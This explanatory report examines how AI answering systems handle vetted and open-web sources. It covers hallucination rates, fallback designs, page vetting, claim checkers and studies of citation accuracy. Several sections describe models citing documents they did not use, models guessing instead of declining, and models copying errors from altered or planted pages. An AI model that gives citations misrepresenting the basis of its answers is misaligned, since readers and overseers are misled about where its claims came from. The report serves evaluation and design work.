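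Argon had no corpus and received the same instruction as the other models, yet it almost always declined or gave a partial answer on the questions it could not get right. So developers can get a system to decline without a closed corpus, which weakens the argument that a system needs one to recognise when it has no answer. The large differences between the models must come mostly from how developers build and train them.

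Progress over the past year also suggests that guessing can be fixed. Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in 2025, and only three gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%. By October 2026, Carbon's right answers exceeded its wrong ones by 54 points.

However, a new release may not improve on the last one. GPT-6 Astra scored 50% in October, and its successor scored 59%. Carbon answers more questions correctly than Argon but also guesses more. An organisation that relies on a model not to guess would have to retest it after every update, whereas the owner of a closed index can also set a rule outside the model, such as refusing to answer whenever the search returns only poor matches. In late October, Google was offering the two low-guessing Gemini models only to selected users.

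The rates also depend on the questions. On the previous version of the test, Argon's rate was 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), while GPT-6 Astra's was 51%, almost the same as on the new one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% at first and 2% a few hours later. OpenAI was clearly not measuring how often the model guesses on expert questions it cannot answer, so buyers can't usefully compare its 2% with a rate of about 50% from another test.

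The test allows no tools, so it measures open generation without web search. A model that can search may look up the coal coke figure instead of guessing, and supporters expect people to use these systems with search. This works only if the model searches when it needs to. Jackson and colleagues warn that models that judge their own limits poorly search unnecessarily and fail to search when they should, so a model that guesses freely without tools may also guess when it can search. A model that does search can still retrieve a page that somebody planted.

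## The case for combining vetted and open sources

A system limited to vetted sources can't answer some questions. A system that searches the open web can answer them, but it relies partly on pages that experts reject. Some designers think a system can use both kinds of source if it treats them differently. For example, a hospital chatbot could answer from the hospital's guidelines when they cover the question, search more widely when they don't, and tell the doctor which of the two it used.

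### Searching the vetted corpus first

The most direct design searches the vetted corpus first and uses other sources, called a fallback, only if the passages it finds are not good enough to answer from. iatroX, a clinical reference tool for UK doctors, works this way, according to *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value* (2025). It retrieves up to 15 passages from UK guidelines. If its confidence score is low, it extends the search to published peer-reviewed research and ranks stronger kinds of study above weaker ones. If the score stays below a safety threshold, it declines to answer.

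Much depends on how the system decides whether its vetted collection can answer a question. The test that takes the least computation reuses the similarity score from the search. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agent for Trustworthy Legal Question Answering in Judicial Forensics* (Xi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese legal system that answers from its repository when the match scores above 0.6. But a high score only means that a passage is about the same subject as the question, so an article on last year's tax threshold will match a question about this year's almost perfectly.

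Below 0.6, the system falls back on three models that answer from training, and a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, picks the best answer. People review good answers before the system adds them to the repository, so it can answer the next user who asks the same question. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.883 alone, 0.891 with the repository and 0.914 with both the repository and the fallback. This is weak evidence for the fallback, partly because the Gemini model that picked the answers also graded them. GPT-4o's gain may also have come mostly from letting a better model answer, since DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the three fallback models, scored 0.934 with no documents. When DeepSeek was the main model, the fallback added only 0.001.

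A more expensive test uses a language model to judge the evidence. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes DrugClaw, a system that answers questions about medicines from a closed registry of regulatory and scientific databases. A model rates each draft answer and its evidence from 0 to 1, based on whether the records cover every part of the question, whether each dose and number matches a record, how good the sources are and whether they conflict. If the rating is still below 0.7 after two rounds, DrugClaw searches the web and rewrites the answer. This happened on 23.7% of the test items.

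Wang and colleagues also ran the system with the fallback switched off.

| Score, from 0 to 1 | With web fallback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to drug questions, by an automatic judge | 0.685 | 0.663 |
| Medical exam questions that mention drugs | 0.920 | 0.917 |
| Questions about research abstracts | 0.693 | 0.678 |
| Use of primary rather than second-hand sources | 0.918 | 0.931 |
| Citations that match the expected sources or text | 0.852 | 0.876 |

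Adding web sources made the answers slightly better and the citations slightly worse, though the differences on exam questions and abstracts are well within the margin of error. The system also kept declining when it should, refusing 48% of the drug questions. In 97% of the refusals that the judge could score, the reference answer was also that there was no data.

The test probably understates what a fallback can add, because Wang and colleagues wrote the drug questions from databases that DrugClaw already searches. It may also overstate the system's overall performance, because the scores exclude the 47% of this version's answers on which the judge gave no usable verdict. Counting those answers as wrong lowers this version's combined score for answers and citations from 0.632 to 0.504, just below GPT-5's score without documents (0.513).

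Other systems choose a source for each question instead of working through the sources in a fixed order. *Legal-R1* (2026) trains an agent to decide whether to search legal rules or past judgments next, and when it has enough evidence to stop. *DCD* (2026) sends each question down a hierarchy of subject areas, collections and documents. It warns that a mistake near the top confines the search to the wrong part, but does not measure how often this happens. In a system with a web tier, such a mistake would look like a gap in the corpus, so the question would go to the web even though a vetted answer existed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every such decision with its reasoning, which would let an operator find these cases.

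The same guide suggests searching several sources at once for ambiguous questions and merging the rankings. This avoids the sufficiency test, but web pages can then take space in the prompt from vetted sources. The Icelandic service Evrópuvefur could still benefit from this approach. Reviewers noticed that several web answers did not use a better article in the service's own archive. Einarsson and colleagues had deliberately left the archive off the web mode's list of preferred sites, but they suggest adding it as an easy improvement.

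### Labels and user-set limits

When an answer mixes vetted and open sources, readers need to know which source each statement came from. Software can print the source beside each statement, much as NIST's chatbot prints page numbers under its answers.

Labels can also guide the model. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) describes a system that sorts medical facts into three tiers. The prompt tells the model to rely mainly on the core tier, use the extended tier as support, and never present exploratory facts as definite conclusions. The system also restricts the use of exploratory facts for doses, contraindications and adverse reactions, where a mistake could injure someone.

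A source's tier usually depends on what kind of document it is, which is only a rough guide to whether its statements are right. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) ranks current guidelines first, professional consensus statements second, and textbooks and hospital procedures third, but cautions that this ranking is not a validated grading system.

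Einarsson and colleagues also suggest letting users choose the permitted domains before they ask. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) has a model identify the information a medical question calls for, then write three to five searches restricted to suitable sites, such as NICE for guidelines or Drugs.com for medicines. A user-set filter would work the same way, but with the user's list instead of the developer's. The search tool would have to enforce the list, because putting one in the prompt had little effect in the Icelandic test.

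User-set source filters would help a researcher who knows the good journals in a field. But someone who trusts a propaganda site could add it to the list, so these filters are better at giving people control than at protecting them.

### Vetting each page before citing it

Einarsson and colleagues propose having a second language model judge every cited page against written criteria for a trustworthy source while the user waits, instead of leaving that judgment to the reader. They have not built this, but their reviewers' 128 objections to sources could supply a test set and the criteria, since each complaint could become a rule. In 77 written comments on web pages, the most common complaints were that the outlet was partisan (17), that the page was an opinion piece (16), and that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available (15).

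Librarians' checklists offer existing criteria for judging sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) used one called CRAAP (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose) to score 1,517 references from nine chatbots by hand. Each criterion was worth up to 4 points, and average scores ranged from 11.65 out of 20 for Hunyuan-TurboS to 15.48 for ChatGPT and Claude.

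Their example shows why a total score is a poor filter. A social media post by someone without credentials got 1 for authority and 2 for accuracy. But it was recent, on topic and fairly neutral, so its total was 14, well above Hunyuan's average. An automatic vetter should therefore require a minimum score on each criterion.

Vetting pages one at a time also cannot detect a one-sided answer, because each source may pass even if they all favor the same side. Einarsson and colleagues therefore want a separate check for balance.

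### Checking each claim: VerifAI

A model can misreport a good page and so give a wrong answer. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for biomedical questions that compares each claim in an answer with the source it cites. The system searches 25.5 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It does not search the web, but a system that combines vetted and open sources could run the same kind of check on web pages.

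VerifAI combines keyword search with search by meaning and passes the ten best abstracts to a small language model, Mistral 7B. Košprdić and colleagues fine-tuned this model on example answers with references so that it writes a PubMed ID after each claim. On 908 test questions, this training cut invented PubMed IDs from 26 to 3.

A separate model then compares each claim with the abstract it cites and classifies the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. The interface shows supported sentences in green, partly supported ones in orange, contradicted ones in red and those without a reference in grey. Hovering over a sentence shows the closest sentence from the abstract. VerifAI still displays claims that fail the check, so an operator who wanted to block them before release would have to add a rule to do so.

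VerifAI uses a separate checker that tests only whether the abstract implies the claim, whereas NIST's chatbot has a model check its own work.

The checker was right on 89% of 122 pairs of claims and abstracts, compared with 80–81% for three versions of GPT-4. On a second test, which used health claims from search results about COVID-19 and had three answer options, it was right only 52% of the time. That beat the previous best for a model trained on the same material, but it suggests the checker may be unreliable on claims from the web.

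Košprdić and colleagues also tested the whole VerifAI system on 178 questions with expert-written answers. Its answers matched the experts' conclusions 81% of the time, as graded by GPT-4 Turbo, when it was given the ten abstracts that experts had selected. This fell to 71% when it used abstracts from its own search, which found none of the experts' abstracts for 42 of the questions.

The checker was worst at detecting contradictions. When it was tested on VerifAI's own search results, GPT-4o's labels agreed with only 8% of the claims it marked as contradicted, and it caught 22% of the contradictions GPT-4o had labeled. In the first test, one claim said that the most common side effects of semaglutide were cardiovascular. The abstract said they were gastrointestinal, but the checker answered "no evidence". A rule that released only supported claims would still have blocked this one. Marking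 a contradicted claim as supported is more dangerous, and the checker did that with 4 of the 27 contradictions in the first test.

Even a perfect citation checker would compare a claim only with the page cited for it. Thomas Germain's made-up article about hot dogs, for example, fully supports the claim that he is the champion, so a system that cites the web also has to vet the pages themselves.

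### One question through a tiered system

Suppose Evrópuvefur had combined these designs before the 2026 referendum, and a voter asked in July whether a yes vote on 29 August would take Iceland into the EU. The articles and scores below are invented.

1. **Archive search.** The best match is a 2012 article saying that voters will decide on membership once the talks are over. Its similarity score is 0.82. A system that tested only for similarity would stop here and could answer yes, from a vetted article about a different vote.
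2. **Sufficiency test.** A model reads the question and the article, notices the dates and rates the evidence at 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the system searches the web. If the model overlooked the dates, the system would never do so. If it were too strict, it would go to the web for questions that the archive answers well.
3. **Web search.** The search returns parliament's resolution, a news report and a column warning that a yes vote "takes us into the EU". It could also have missed the resolution.
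4. **Page vetting.** A second model rejects the column as opinion. It might have let the column through if the page looked like news, or rejected the resolution because it cites no sources.
5. **Writing.** The model drafts two statements. The first, from the resolution, is that the vote decides only whether to resume talks. The second, from the 2012 article, is that a referendum on membership would follow.
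6. **Claim check.** Both statements match their sources, so both pass. But the second describes a plan from 2012, and the check cannot tell whether it still holds.
7. **Labelling.** The voter sees this:

| Statement | Origin |
|---|---|
| The August vote decides only whether to resume talks. | Web: parliament's resolution, May 2026 |
| A referendum on membership would follow the talks. | Evrópuvefur archive, 2012 |

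In this example, the web statement is the reliable one and the vetted statement may be out of date. Labeling the latter only as "vetted" would mislead the voter, so the label also needs to include the date.

### Whether readers use the labels

Critics object that people ignore this kind of information, and the evidence on clicking supports them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 Americans for a month and found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to Google's AI-generated summaries. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students still clicked no more than about 12% of any system's references, and they were mostly satisfied with the answers.

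Readers also find the mere presence of citations reassuring. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but people who checked them trusted the answers less.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Each of 5,151 American chatbot users saw a screenshot of one answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. Some screenshots showed source icons, a confidence rating or both. On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart.

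The source icons had only small effects on first impressions, and these disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Confidence labels mattered slightly more. Participants rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, a gap about as large as the one between right and wrong answers. A misleading label could therefore be about as harmful as an accurate one is helpful. However, participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would check them.

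None of these studies tested a label that separates vetted from web sources, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals for labels and filters are untested. Such a label might work better than a row of links, because readers could see whether a source is vetted without clicking.

Better design can help too. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested an interface that shows the evidence within the answer, first an excerpt from the source and then the sources that the excerpt cites. In a lab study, participants correcting AI-generated claims produced substantially better revisions with it than with a tool for chatting with papers, for about the same effort. Unlike most people using a search engine, they had been given time and a reason to check. For everyone else, an operator can use software to act on the labels, for example by blocking any dose that comes only from the web.

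### What the fallback and the checks cost

The fallback also brings back the risks of the web, but only for questions the vetted collection can't answer. The hypothetical system from the start of this report declined 252 of 1,000 questions. Suppose it sends those to the web instead and gets 80% of them right. It gains about 202 right answers, and its wrong answers rise from 64 to about 114. A system that used the web for all 1,000 questions with the same accuracy would give 200 wrong answers.

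With c and r again standing for the harm from a wrong answer and from a refusal, the fallback is worthwhile when

c < 4 + 5r.

If refusals do no harm, the fallback is worth having as long as a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a refusal does as much harm as a right answer does good, the limit rises to nine times. An operator could therefore allow the fallback for questions about opening hours and switch it off for questions about drug doses.

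The 80% figure may be too generous. Questions that a good corpus cannot answer are often about new or obscure subjects, where Alyukov and colleagues found that the web has little information and is easy to fill with falsehoods. Page vetting matters most for these questions, but it is the least tested part of the design.

Extra checks take time and money. DrugClaw's version with the evidence test and fallback takes 46 seconds and costs 2.5 cents per question, compared with 14 seconds and 1.2 cents for a single pass. VerifAI runs its checker once for every claim. Operators can reduce the time and money spent on vetting pages by doing it only when the system uses the web, which in DrugClaw's test was about a quarter of the time.

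The checks' mistakes are harder to avoid. In its best test, VerifAI's checker recognised 88% of supported claims. If its errors are independent, an answer with five supported claims would have all five accepted only 53% of the time (0.88⁵). The operator of a strict system would then remove at least one supported claim from almost half of such answers, or pay someone to review them.

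## Whether the cited sources support the answers

The traceability argument for vetted sources assumes that each answer links to a passage that backs it up. Closing the collection limits where a link can lead, but the model still writes the statement beside the link. Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot how soon they can drive after a hernia operation. The chatbot answers "after two weeks" and cites a leaflet. This citation could fail in four ways:

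- The leaflet does not exist.
- The leaflet exists but covers only lifting, so it does not support the answer.
- The leaflet says two weeks, but the model answered from memory and attached the leaflet because it agreed.
- The leaflet says two weeks, but only for keyhole surgery, and the patient had open surgery. The quotation is accurate and still misleads.

Anyone can detect an invented leaflet by looking for it, and a careful reader will notice one that covers only lifting. But nothing on the screen reveals that the model answered from memory, and a patient who doesn't know that the type of surgery matters has no reason to doubt the quotation. (A false quotation from a real judgment, such as lawyers have submitted in a court brief, is a failure of support. The judgment exists but does not contain the words.)

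### Sources that do not exist

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined 53,090 web addresses cited by ten commercial models and research agents, and 168,021 more from three models answering questions in 32 academic fields. The systems had invented 3% to 13% of the addresses.

Retrieval can solve the problem of made-up web addresses even on the open web. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports the first results of SourceCheckup, a system for testing medical citations that Kevin Wu and colleagues published in full in 2025. Four of the five models they tested made up a significant share of the web addresses they cited, but a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering did not.

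The risk of invented references depends largely on whether software or the model writes them. In NIST's chatbot, software copies the link from the stored record of a page, so the page must be in the collection. A model that writes its own references can invent one even when its prompt contains real documents. VerifAI's model still did this three times after training.

OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool that uses retrieval, did very well in a test of its references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 references in its answers. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. If the references were independent, finding no fabrications among this many would put the true fabrication rate below about 0.06%.

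However, Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims. Answers averaged about 33 references, far more than a busy doctor is likely to open. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, also found that the tool avoided fabricated citations but sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately, so a vendor's promise of real references does not guarantee that they support the answers.

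### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of support:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

They count every statement about the world as needing support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

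Suppose a tenant asks a housing authority's chatbot about getting a deposit back. The answer has five statements and six citations.

| Statement | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord must return the deposit within 14 days. | A | Yes |
| The landlord may deduct the cost of damage. | B | Yes |
| | C | No, it is about rent increases |
| The landlord must list every deduction. | D | Yes |
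| The tenant can appeal to the rent board. | E | Yes |
| The appeal is free. | F | No, it does not mention a fee |

The citations support four of the five statements, so recall is 4/5 = 0.80. Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 4/6 = 0.67.

Precision and recall detect different faults. Leaving out pages C and F would raise the chatbot's precision to 1.00, but the tenant would still have no evidence that the appeal is free. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

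Neither one measures whether a statement is true. The appeal may well be free even if no cited page supports that, and if page A is out of date, the 14-day rule counts as supported even though it is wrong.

Liu and colleagues count a citation that supports only part of a sentence as supporting if the sentence's citations together support all of it. For example, if "Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol" cites one page for each half, both citations count. If the two pages together left part of the sentence unsupported, neither would count.

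"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" reports a study from early 2023 in which 34 people judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Each search engine received 1,450 queries, ranging from past Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

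Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copy or closely paraphrase web pages. Copied sentences match their source, but they often don't fit the question. A system restricted to quoting would face the same trade-off.

Human judging is slow and expensive. In the same year, Tianyu Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark in which models cite supplied passages for each sentence they write and software scores the citations. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes ALCE's protocol as having become the de facto standard.

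### Support in newer systems

The SourceCheckup team asked five models 1,200 medical questions and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 with web search cited real pages, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in any of the sources it cited. Nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

In one error, GPT-4 stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but cited a source that had concluded the opposite. In another, it recommended a starting shock of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator, but cited a source that covered only another type. Both sources were on the right subject, and an editor could reasonably have approved either for a medical collection.

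GPT-4 did best on questions based on the Mayo Clinic's patient pages and on UpToDate, and worst on those based on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Its sources fully supported only 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions. A closed medical tool for the public would receive many questions like these.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report. They gave the models 130 research queries and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. The table shows four of the models.

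| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who checked a few links in GPT-5.4's report would find a working page on the right subject nearly every time, but more than half the time the page would not support the facts in the sentence that cited it.

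When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and of sources that were on topic stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

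The scores may be too harsh. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge that rated topics was given only 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge that rated facts had the same limit, it would have missed any support further down the page. The models are also several releases old. But *DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al., 2026) audited research systems by a different method and found a similar range of citation accuracy, 40–80%.

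These four studies tested systems that use the open web, and Onweller and colleagues note that their results exclude companies' private collections. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) provides some evidence about vetted sources, using 249 questions about drug doses generated from pages of UpToDate, a reference that doctors use. When the prompt contained the correct text, GPT-4o got 86% of the doses right, Claude Opus 83% and Llama 3 60%. Poor retrieval and bad sources cannot explain the errors, because the models had the right passage from UpToDate, though a few questions may have been ambiguous because GPT-4o wrote them. On questions about people's names, the same three models scored 93–99% with the correct text.

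Newer models presumably misread fewer doses, but a model can still give an answer that the vetted page in its prompt does not support. Legal research tools with closed databases have also cited real cases for claims those cases do not support.

### Whether the model used the source

Even perfect recall and precision would not show that the answer came from the cited pages. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful if the model also retrieved that document and was influenced by it when writing the statement.

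Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model may take the answer "Berlin" from a document and cite that document. Or it may produce the answer from its training, then search for a document that agrees and cite that one, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same text and link either way. Some systems post-rationalise by design, because they write the answer first and search for sources afterwards.

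Someone who only wants to check a fact may not care whether the model used the document, since the document supports the fact. But faithfulness matters to the owner of a vetted collection, whose argument about correction assumes that answers change when the documents do. Suppose the law changes and editors update page A in the deposit example from 14 days to 21. If the model was using the page, its answer changes too. If it was answering from memory, it may go on giving 14 days and citing page A, which now contradicts it. Before the update, recall and precision would have been the same in both cases.

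*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a further problem in law, which is that models can name a real and accurate authority on which their verdict does not depend. A lawyer who prepared a response to that authority would not be addressing the actual basis for the verdict.

Adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not change a faithful citation. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for RAG. They took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before, and 55% when it was one that the model had cited for another statement.

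Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that this experiment lacked a control. A model might have cited some of these documents without any planted phrase. For documents that the model had already cited for something else, their control rate was 100% because of how the test selects them, so a raw figure like the 55% may show very little. For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so the objection does not affect the 57%.

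Khan and Bhuyan's own rates were much lower. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, giving it five passages per question and telling it to use nothing else. After they doctored one passage, the model moved its citation to that passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

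They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller one.

A moved citation shows that the model attaches references loosely, but doesn't prove the answer came from memory. The model could have read the article on Ledger and then picked the wrong number. The planted words also make the cartoon summary look a little like a source.

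**Altering the source.** A more direct test is to change a fact in the sources. Abbas and colleagues had models answer questions from five retrieved passages, then picked out the answers containing a value, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages. They replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked the questions again. A model that gave the false value must have used the passages, while one that repeated the original must have used its memory, because the original was no longer in the prompt.

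The smallest of five Qwen2.5 models drew 1.2% of its claims from memory, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, drew 13.3%. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, drew 15.7%. The four models that cited reliably gave citations for 89–100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

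These figures depend on how far the false date is from the true one. The largest Qwen model relied on its memory for 8.5% of claims when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and for 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In about a quarter of all cases, it gave an unanticipated response, reporting both the date in the passage and the date it remembered, and objecting that the source seemed wrong. For a vetted collection, this may be the best response to a conflict, because it makes the reader aware of the conflict.

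ClashEval ran a similar test on larger commercial models, with 1,294 questions on six subjects. Wu and colleagues first recorded each model's answer without a document, then supplied a document with either the right answer or an altered one. The table covers the cases in which either the document or the model's original answer was right, but not both.

| Model | Followed a wrong document although its memory was right | Kept a wrong answer from memory although the document was right |
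|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

The right-hand column is encouraging for owners of vetted collections, because the models seldom gave a wrong answer from memory when the document was right. The middle column shows why vetting is more important, because the models often copied an error from a document even when they could answer correctly without it.

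Models were less likely to use a value from a document the further it was from the answer they gave from memory. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug. It switched to the document's figure when that was the correct 30 mg, and also when it was a false 45 mg. When the document gave 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. This protects against gross misprints, but it also means that a model is most likely to ignore a vetted document when the correct value is far from the model's own answer.

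Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed the document it was given more often when told to use only that document than when told it could use its judgment. A closed system that gives the strict instruction is less likely to repeat outdated information from the model's training, but more likely to repeat errors in its own collection.

**Removing the source.** Researchers can also delete a passage and measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes. When Abbas and colleagues compared this method with their altered-date test, deleting one passage at a time scored only 0.54–0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method can miss a passage that the model used, because the model may already know the fact or find it in another passage.

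The best approach compared how likely the model was to write the disputed word with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79, which Abbas and colleagues consider too inaccurate to act on, because the approach detects what the model had learned rather than what it used.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) considers whether models choose citations through shortcuts, such as matching a name in the question to a name in a document. By intervening in a model's internal computation, the researchers could get it to add missing citations, and they significantly improved its citation accuracy on questions with several documents. This requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who uses a commercial model through its maker's website doesn't have.

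### How well software checks support

Automated support checkers, such as VerifAI's, compare each claim with the passage it cites. Some use a small model trained for this task, which is called natural language inference. Others prompt a general language model to do it.

SourceCheckup compared GPT-4's verdicts with doctors' on whether sources supported hundreds of statements. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This suggests that GPT-4 is a good checker, but also that whether a source supports a statement is partly a matter of opinion.

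*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) found the same at a competition for search systems. Human judges and GPT-4o each rated whether passages supported sentences written by 45 systems on 36 topics. They gave identical ratings 56% of the time when the humans rated from scratch, and 72% when the humans edited existing ratings. They disagreed mainly over partial support. When another person and another model reviewed the disagreements, both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge. Some judges had not read the passages carefully.

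A support score depends partly on how strict the judge is, so scores from studies with different judges are not comparable. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge on only 50 to 100 decisions that people had reviewed.

Smaller checkers can do much worse. Abbas and colleagues ran a standard one on the claims from their altered-date test, and it could not tell which claims came from memory and which came from the passages. Three other checkers did no better. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a support checker has no mismatch to find. That is right for ordinary use but not for this experiment, because they had removed the original date from every passage, so each claim from memory contradicted the page it cited. A competent checker should have detected this, but on one model this checker rated the claims from memory as slightly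 better supported than the others. The result is therefore as much evidence of weak checkers as of unfaithful citations.

Even an accurate checker produces many false alarms if most statements are supported. Suppose a closed system writes 1,000 statements, its sources support 950 of them, and the checker correctly classifies 90% of both the supported and the unsupported ones. It flags 45 of the 50 unsupported statements, but also 95 supported ones, so about two thirds of its warnings are wrong. The measured support rate would be 86%, when the true rate is 95%.

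### Which failures a closed collection removes

Invented sources are the only one of the four failures that a closed collection can fully remove, and only if software, rather than the AI model, writes the references. A web search tool that copies addresses from its results can also prevent invented sources, so this is a weak reason to close the collection.

Cited sources probably support the answers more often when the collection is closed. A system that reads three passages from an index has less to mix up than an agent that makes 150 searches. The collection's owner also keeps the text, whereas a web page can change or disappear after the system cites it. Software can compare every quotation with the stored text and block any that does not match. Onweller and colleagues mention a citation feature from Anthropic that returns the exact position of the cited text, which makes this comparison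 simple. But checking a paraphrase still takes judgment, and none of these citation studies tested the same model on both a closed collection and the open web, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A closed collection does not stop a model from citing sources it did not use. Khan and Bhuyan gave models only five passages to cite and told them to use nothing else, but the models' citations still moved to passages that did not answer the question. The collection's owner can test for this by changing a few facts in a copy of the collection and checking whether the answers change.

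Vetting helps prevent misleading quotations from documents that are unsuitable as a whole, such as outdated ones, but not from sound documents that are wrong for the person asking. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether a source is suitable as a separate question from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. To judge suitability, someone has to consider the source's date, its authority, the design of the study and the people it covered. Recall and precision measure none of this. They also miss selective quotation, and Venkit et al. found that research systems remained highly one-sided on debate questions. In the hernia example, the chatbot correctly quoted an accurate leaflet, but to avoid the mistake it would have had to ask which operation the patient had.

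## What tests of legal research tools found

Legal research offers the fullest public record of how closed collections perform, because outside researchers have tested the products and lawyers' mistakes end up in public court files. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI fabrications, according to a database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most of these decisions involve people representing themselves.

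LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023, they began connecting language models to their databases of judgments and statutes. Thomson Reuters told customers that it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, promised that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". In early 2024, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said on a podcast that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for these claims.

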